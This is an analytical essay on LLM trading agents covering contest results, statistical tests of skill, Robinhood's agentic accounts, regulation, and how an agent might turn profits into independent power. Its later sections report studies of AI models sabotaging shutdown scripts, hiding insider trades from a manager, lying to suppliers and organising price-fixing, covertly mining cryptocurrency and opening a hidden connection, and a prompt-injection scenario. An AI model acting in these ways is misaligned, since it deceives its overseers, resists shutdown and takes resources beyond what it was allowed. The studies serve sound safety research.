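| AI-Trader | October and November 2025 | American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies | Three of six models beat the index in American shares, none in Chinese shares and one in cryptocurrencies |
| StockBench | March to June 2025 | 20 large American companies' shares, simulated | Most models struggled to beat buying and holding |
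| LiveTradeBench | 50 days in 2025 | American shares and prediction markets, simulated | High scores on a general chatbot ranking did not mean higher returns |
| Agentic Trader | Published in July 2026 | Currencies | Returns ranged from +9.9% to −15.1% |

The winners changed from test to test. Qwen3-Max won the first Alpha Arena season with a 22.3% gain, according to *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* (Jiemian). In AI-Trader, at about the same time, it came fifth of six in American shares and last in Chinese shares. DeepSeek was one of two profitable models in Alpha Arena's first season but made the largest loss in the Hong Kong test.

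Trading frequency also changed between contests. Qwen made only 43 trades in the contest it won, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 and lost more than half its money, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). In one of the stock contests, Qwen made 1,418 trades, and the best performer, Grok 4.20, made 158.

Qian and colleagues are more hopeful than most. They argue that agents can consistently beat buying and holding, and that an agent's design matters more than its model. Their results support the first claim poorly, because every agent earned less on Tesla than someone who held the share. The second claim rests partly on a design with odd results. On every asset, its returns were identical to two decimal places whichever of the five models it used.

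ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that a blog called Flat Circle tracked 11 public contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Reading only about the winners would therefore give a misleading impression of how the entrants did overall.

### An account that beat the market without its language models

In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that their paper-trading account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%.

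The researchers designed a system in which two language-model analysts would assess company news and the economy. Fixed rules would then combine their reports with recent price changes to choose about ten stocks. If an analyst gave no usable answer, a simpler rule would replace it. The account used these substitute rules for the entire period, so no language model influenced its trades.

The account was also much riskier than the fund. Its largest fall from a peak was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and it earned less return for each unit of risk. Its money was concentrated in a few rising stocks, which did very well in the spring and lost heavily in July.

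Jia and colleagues then used historical data to estimate what the analysts would have added. Three versions of the system, one without language models and two with them, gained between 55.5% and 58.7%. In the version with the highest return, the economic analyst decided how much cash to hold and chose 5% on nearly every date. A rule that always held 5% in cash did about as well.

Even the version without language models returned 25.8 percentage points more in this reconstruction than the actual paper-trading account did over the same dates, partly because the reconstruction assumed trades that the account never made. A simulated return can be wrong by more than the advantage researchers hope to find.

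### How long it takes to recognise skill

The Sharpe ratio is the usual measure of return relative to risk. Suppose a strategy earns μ a year on average, above the interest on cash, and σ is the standard deviation of its yearly return. Its Sharpe ratio is

S = μ / σ

After T years, the average return has a standard error of σ/√T, which is its typical distance from the true average. Dividing the average return by this error gives

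t = μ / (σ/√T) = S√T

By convention, researchers treat a return as distinguishable from zero when t is at least 1.96. A strategy with no skill produces a value that far from zero, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Setting t to 1.96 gives the number of years needed:

T = (1.96 / S)²

This is optimistic, because a skilful trader will still fall below the threshold half the time through bad luck. To have an 80% chance of passing, the trader needs about (2.8 / S)² years.

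| True Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In a 17-day contest, an agent would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9 to pass, whereas many professional investors would be pleased with a ratio of 1.

Passing a significance test is not enough to show skill, because a rising market can make an unskilled trader look good. Holding Tesla shares during Agent Market Arena had a Sharpe ratio of 6.00, which gives a t-statistic of about 2.4 over two months. The best agent's ratio was 6.47. A fair test of its skill would use the difference between its daily returns and Tesla's, but two months is very little time to measure such a small difference.

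Contests with many entrants also produce lucky winners. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading with assets and leverage similar to Alpha Arena's. Midway through the first season, when the leading models had more than doubled their money, about 10% of the random traders had done as well as the best model. With six independent random traders, the chance of at least one doing that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The leading models later lost most of their gains.

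Even tiny changes can affect the results. Barton and colleagues ran otherwise identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other gained $21.

Frequent trading can shorten the time it takes to tell skill from luck. A program that wins 50.75% of its even-money bets, the rate Robert Mercer gave for Renaissance, needs about 17,000 independent bets to show skill, and a fast trading firm can make that many in a day. Qwen made 43 trades in its winning season. A trader making that few even-money bets would have to win about 65% of them to show skill. An LLM agent can trade more often, but each trade costs money, and many trades based on the same market movement count as little more than one independent bet.

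The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that a model lacks skill. GPT-5's loss of 63% in 17 days shows that it took dangerous risks, but a skilful trader with high leverage could also lose heavily in that time. The repeated losses across different contests, and the second fleet's losses before fees, are better evidence that these agents had no useful edge.

### Newer models and better equipment

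Most of these contests tested models from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. *LiveMACE* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and two other models with paper accounts from 13 April to 13 May 2026. It measured four skills as well as returns, and a different model led on each. GPT-5.4 was best at using tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro at following rules. The models often ranked differently on tool use than on returns from the same accounts.

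*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in a simulated contest with American shares, where models that could explain financial ideas well often failed to trade profitably. In a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that models are good at research but do not yet weigh each piece of information correctly. They tend to mistime trades, choose the wrong size and trade too often.

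These weaknesses may not last. Alpha Arena's next season, which had not begun by late November 2026, is due to give agents web search and more time to reason. DX Research Group trained a model on 41,203 turns from its own records, and the model's score on the company's internal test of trading decisions improved from 119 to 96 (lower is better). This early result does not show that the model can make a profit.

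Models already do better on narrower tasks. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asks them to predict whether companies' earnings estimates will rise or fall, and ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. The firm's head, Doug Clinton, said results tend to improve with each new release. In *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the trading firm Optiver describes giving language models its exam for interns and finding them surprisingly good at the basics.

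The public contests also put agents at a disadvantage. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, pointed out that the agents lack the private research and efficient execution of a top hedge fund, and he expects them to do better inside one. A fund could also let an agent design and test conventional trading programs instead of asking it for an order every few minutes.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that if an agent becomes consistently profitable, outsiders may not hear about it for some time. He considers the results so far indistinguishable from random. But anyone who finds a strategy that works will want to keep it secret, since competitors who copy it will reduce its profits. Public contests therefore probably understate what the best private agents can earn.

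## What an LLM agent could do with money beyond trading

A program that sends orders to Nasdaq cannot request a cash transfer, because the order message has no field for one. The language models in Alpha Arena could not make a transfer either, but only because Nof1's software accepted nothing except trading instructions. A language model's text can be an order, an email, a computer program or a purchase form, and the agent's permissions determine which of these have any effect. An owner can give an agent new actions in a few minutes by connecting another account or tool, without retraining the model.

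Some permissions are much broader than they look. An agent that can run programs can write software for tasks nobody listed, and an agent with a web browser and a card number can buy from any shop that takes the card. A short table of fields cannot describe everything such an agent can do.

Language models can also answer the two questions that Carlsmith uses to test for strategic awareness. A current model can explain that more computing power would let it run more copies of itself, and it can describe what would probably happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The evidence is mixed on whether models use such predictions in their plans.

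In 2025 Palisade Research gave several models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tried the same setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that obeying the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The models may therefore have resisted shutdown only to finish the task. Even so, they acted on a prediction that they would be shut down, which none of the older trading programs could do.

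### Robinhood's agentic accounts

On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to its trading platform. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model call an outside service's tools. The agent can run on Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or another system the customer chooses.

The customer opens a separate account for the agent and puts money into it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in that account, but it can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A customer might tell it to buy $100 of a stock whenever the price falls 2% in a day. If the customer has also told it not to ask for approval, it places the trades on its own.

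Robinhood (2026) promised a notification for every trade and a button that disconnects the agent. Under its terms, the firm does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents, and customers bear the losses.

These arrangements recreate some of the limits around a conventional trading program:

| Control | Conventional trading program | Outside agent on Robinhood |
|---|---|---|
| Possible trades | Whatever the exchange's order messages can express | Whatever Robinhood's trading tools can express |
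| Capital | A limit set by the firm or its broker | The money in the separate account |
| Monitoring | Staff at the firm and the broker | The customer, with the help of notifications |
| Kill switch | Staff can stop the program | The customer can disconnect the agent |
| Review of the program | The firm that runs it has to test it | None by Robinhood |
| Actions outside the market | None | Whatever else the customer has connected |

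The capital limit is the most reliable of these. An agent with $1,500 in its account cannot build up billions of dollars of unwanted positions, as Knight's router did, however badly it misreads an instruction. The Market Access Rule still applies to the broker that sends the agent's orders to an exchange.

The list of trading tools is narrow too. At first agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held. They can now trade options and cryptocurrencies as well, but they cannot transfer, stake or lend cryptocurrency, according to Finder, a website that compares financial products. (Staking means locking up coins to earn a reward.)

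Monitoring is much weaker than at a trading firm. Knight's senior staff were professionals at their desks, and they still watched a position grow for 45 minutes without finding the cause. A Robinhood customer may be asleep when the notification arrives. Robinhood warns in its terms that an agent may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

Robinhood also doesn't control the agent's other tools. If a customer has connected the same agent to an email account and a web browser, an attacker could hide instructions in a web page (prompt injection), and the agent might follow them. It might buy shares that the attacker wants to sell, or email the attacker a list of the customer's holdings. The separate account limits the trading loss but doesn't stop the agent from sending the email.

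### An agent with a credit card

On the same day, Robinhood launched a credit card for agents. The customer connects an agent to a virtual card, sets a spending limit and decides whether to approve each purchase. Most of Robinhood's examples are ordinary shopping, such as trainers and dog toys, but one is a website domain. An agent that can buy a domain can probably also rent a server, if the seller accepts the card and the limit is high enough.

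This adds something like the "buy computers" action from the small decision problem. But only the customer can change the card's limit, so an agent that doubles the money in its trading account can still spend only as much on the card as before.

That separation depends on how Robinhood designed these two products. A customer could give the same agent access to a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet elsewhere, and Robinhood's spending limit would not apply there.

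### How many people use them

Other brokers began offering agents at about the same time: Public on 31 March, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Webull also offers agents, which can trade futures.

The Information reported that by early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts at Robinhood, which then had 27.7 million customers. Many of the account holders were experimenting. Some set agents against each other or compared an agent's results with their own, and others used agents mainly for research.

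Robinhood (2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by the end of September, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per customer, so most of the calls were presumably requests for information. Finder reports about 200,000 customers, with $1.6 billion of trading between them.

The accounts held more than $250 million by late October, Robinhood's chief executive said on an earnings call, published in Chinese as 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is between $1,250 and $1,700 per customer, and about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers kept with the firm. It would be about 0.02% of an average day's trading in American shares, too little to cause a crash like the one in 2010.

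In September Robinhood also announced agents that run inside its own app. Customers choose among models from several AI companies and must approve each trade unless they turn approvals off. Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents when Finder reviewed them. A planned feature called Loops will let the in-app agents repeat a strategy around the clock.

### Professional traders and regulators

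Institutions have been more cautious. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders consider agents that trade by themselves a distant prospect. They cite the danger of a rogue agent and the value of human relationships. Their jobs depend on this being right, but they also know what a large trading error costs.

Large American banks are nevertheless giving agents real work in trading, treasury and wealth management, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026). Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* describes a hypothetical $2 billion hedge fund with three agents, one of which checks the portfolio against its risk limits. The article recommends that pension funds ask who monitors a manager's agents and whether the kill switch works. An agent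 that checks risk limits would be much harder to test than a conventional risk system.

On 23 June 2026 seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent 13 questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They asked when an agent's developer would have to register as an investment adviser, and whether a broker's legal duties change when a customer uses an outside agent. They also asked whether the SEC had required position limits, order-size limits or approval procedures, and whether it had studied the risk of many agents making the same trades. They requested answers by 31 July. Finder's later review of Robinhood's agents mentions the deadline but no reply, and describes the rules as unfinished.

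Atkins had already described his general approach in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026). He praised as a model how the SEC let new electronic trading systems develop for several years in the 1990s before it wrote dedicated rules for them. His praise suggests that he would rather watch agentic trading grow for a while than impose detailed limits now.

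Existing law may fit agents badly. Lawyers writing for LexBlog point out that the US ban on spoofing depends on the trader's intentions. Prosecutors could show what the trader Navinder Sarao intended, but if an agent told to make money placed and withdrew similar orders, it is unclear whose intention would count. The CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms, but the lawyers doubt that this settles who is responsible for an agent that one company built, another connected and a customer switched on.

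### Trading on a forbidden tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research described the best-known test of an LLM trader's honesty in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had GPT-4 manage a portfolio at an imaginary investment firm. It could look up market information, trade, write messages, and reason in a private space that its manager supposedly could not see.

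The researchers then put the model under pressure. Its manager wrote that the firm was in trouble and needed better results, and its searches for good trades failed. Next, a colleague told it about an unannounced merger and added that management did not approve of trading on such tips.

GPT-4 bought the shares anyway in about three-quarters of the runs. When it had to explain the trade to its manager, it hid the real reason about 90% of the time, usually citing market trends. If the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said no. In its private reasoning, it had often noted that the tip was inside information and that it should not mention the tip.

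Nobody had trained or instructed GPT-4 to deceive. It traded on the tip less often when it was under less pressure, when its instructions prohibited insider trading, or when it seemed more likely to be caught. This last condition is important for the question of power. A conventional program could learn from experience that certain orders lead to penalties, but GPT-4 took the risk of detection into account the first time it met the situation.

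The experiment used one imaginary company and a model that is now old. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, reused the scenario with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which also concealed insider trades. They were testing whether a simple classifier could detect deception from the model's internal activity. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary conversations, the classifier caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers across their tests. They still considered it too unreliable to be a robust defence.

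In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), researchers connected with the Bank of Italy tested whether a range of language models would commit a larger fraud. Each model played the head of a financial company that could use customers' money to pay its debts, much as FTX and Alameda had done. Some models were far more willing to do this than others, and the risk of punishment generally made misuse less common. A developer's choice of model can therefore greatly affect whether an agent misuses money, but an owner who connects an agent to a brokerage account may know little about how it would behave in such a situation.

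### Agents that run a business

Trading is a narrow way to earn money. An agent that runs a shop has to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. These skills are closer than trading skills to the ones it would need to use money outside the market.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could search the web, change prices, message customers and email people to ask them to restock the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and once told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

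In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made the agents follow stricter procedures, and most of the losses stopped. But the agents were still naive about the law, and were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price until someone pointed out that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model operates a vending machine. In the second version, the model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous record holder, Gemini 3 Pro.

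The models had instructions to do whatever it took to increase their bank balance, and some of the profit came from dishonesty. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged. In a version of the test with several competing machines, it organised a price-fixing agreement. It proposed the agreement in an email, whereas Dou, Goldstein and Ji's trading programs never communicated and needed millions of rounds to learn to keep prices favourable to themselves. Andon Labs thought Claude had probably recognised the test as a simulation, so it might have behaved better with real customers.

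### The mistaken $250,000 transfer

A real agent lost far more than these shops did through a simple mistake. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an OpenAI employee gave a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to make no mistakes. Within three days, the bot tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent everything it had, which it said was worth about $250,000.

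Citigroup made a similar mistake, but its software stopped most of the sale. Lobstar Wilde had permission to transfer its entire wallet, so the only protection was an instruction to be careful. A separate program that refused transfers above $1,000 would have prevented the loss.

Like Knight's malfunction, the accident used up the system's resources and left it weaker. But Knight's router could only trade, while this agent could send money to anyone with a wallet, so it could have paid for a service just as easily.

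### From trading profit to power

To turn trading profits into power of its own, an agent would need to control the money, buy something useful with it and keep operating if its owner objected. It would probably also have to conceal some of this, since an owner who noticed early could stop it. Researchers have found evidence for some of these steps, mostly in separate tests.

Agents can already control money, most easily through a cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet needs only a secret key, which software can create and store, whereas a bank account requires a person or company with identity documents. However, some agents have much less control over their money than they seem to. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X. The bot then promoted a memecoin that strangers had created, and the coins people sent it became worth millions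 of dollars. The bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet.

An LLM agent could also buy computing power. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that measure the skills an agent would need to copy itself and survive without help. The tasks cover getting money and other resources, copying a model's files, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running. The first models tested could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Those failures are weak evidence of what agents can do now, because success on the institute's tests of this kind rose from 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

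At the end of 2025, a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had begun mining cryptocurrency on the team's own processors during training. It had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The team's security systems detected the unusual traffic. None of the training tasks called for mining, and the team described it as a side effect of rewarding the agent for using tools successfully. This is the most direct evidence that an agent may turn one resource into another on its own initiative, though it does not establish that the agent had any plan for the money.

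An LLM agent could buy people's help as easily as it could buy computing time. The system that hired a Taskrabbit worker in 2023 paid only for the solution to a visual puzzle, and Project Vend's agent used people to carry boxes. In both cases, the people running the test had arranged the agent's money or helpers. Building a lasting organisation would be much harder, since employees ask whom they work for and may refuse an instruction.

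Persistence costs money too. The price of each decision in Barton and colleagues' comparison of trading models gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose an agent makes a decision every three minutes, day and night, and earns 20% a year on its capital. To pay for its own decisions from its profits, it needs capital of

yearly running cost / 0.20

| Model | Cost per decision | Yearly cost | Capital needed |
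|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $0.49 | $85,800 | $429,000 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | $0.02 | $3,500 | $17,500 |

Robinhood's average agentic account holds less than $1,700, far too little to support an agent running on either model. Lobstar Wilde's wallet would have been enough for the cheaper model, but only if the agent could have earned the 20% return. Most LLM agents have lost money, and no amount of capital makes an agent self-supporting if its return is negative. A better forecaster would need much less capital. Market impact would hardly matter, because the profits needed to pay for one agent are tiny by a trading firm's standards.

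Even an agent that could pay its bills would depend on other people's systems. The company that runs its model could close its account. An agent using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would still have to rent or take over computers to run it on. Cloud companies can also refuse a customer they cannot identify.

Concealment has the strongest experimental support, from the insider-trading tests. But in those tests, GPT-4 only had to hide its reason for one trade from a manager who asked a few questions. Hiding an independent income for months would require false explanations consistent with the records of a broker, a cloud company and perhaps a tax authority, which the agent doesn't control. Robinhood says its support team can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did.

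### Why owners might give agents more freedom

An agent does not need to escape if its owner willingly gives it money and control. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* lists several reasons people might do this, including competition, crime, ethical beliefs and confidence that the system is safe.

Sotala's argument from competition is the most relevant to trading. Firms automate work to save money and act faster, and having a person check each decision reduces both benefits. A firm that removes the check gains an advantage, and its rivals feel pressure to follow. High-frequency trading is one of his examples, because nobody can approve an order in a few microseconds. He adds that an AI system that officially only gives advice could still be in control if its advice had always been good and employees were afraid to overrule it.

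The spread of agentic accounts fits part of this argument. At least four American platforms launched them within about three months. Brokers have a financial reason to offer them. Robinhood, for example, earns much of its income when customers trade, and customers who use outside agents pay for the models themselves. Approving each trade is also awkward if an agent works through the night. But LLM agents are too slow to compete on speed, so the pressure to remove people is much weaker. An agent that holds a share for several weeks loses little by waiting until morning for approval.

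An owner could go further and put an agent in charge of a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing American law may allow this. A person would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as a member. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept such a company. If courts did, the agent's trading profits would belong to a company with no human owner, which would remove one of the main obstacles to the agent turning profit into power.

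In 2017, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist, and Uday Rajan, a finance scholar, expected trading programs to take broader initiative as they became more competent. A simple arbitrage program compares the prices of assets that its designers have chosen, but a more capable one could look for opportunities that nobody had pointed out, and might discover that it could create its own by misleading other traders. They cited a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon that someone filed on the SEC's public database in 2015, which sent Avon's shares sharply higher. A program that only places orders could not have written that document, but a language model could do so easily. Wellman and Rajan concluded that lawmakers needed to clarify the legal boundaries for such agents and develop ways to enforce them.

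Liability is the main reason to expect owners to hold back. A bank whose agent lost a billion dollars would have to answer to its shareholders and regulators, and its managers could lose their jobs. Sotala accepts that this restrains established companies, but he expects start-ups to be bolder because they can lose only what they put in.

Fear of loss limits an agent's freedom most effectively when the party that sets those limits also pays for the agent's mistakes. In retail trading, the platform decides which tools to offer, but all five platforms that Finder examined place the risk of an agent's investment decisions on the customer. The insurance on American brokerage accounts does not cover losses from bad trades, only assets that go missing when a broker fails.

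With about $1,500 at stake, each customer still has a reason to be careful, but not a strong one. Because the account is separate, customers can afford any single mistake, which may also make them more willing to switch approvals off.
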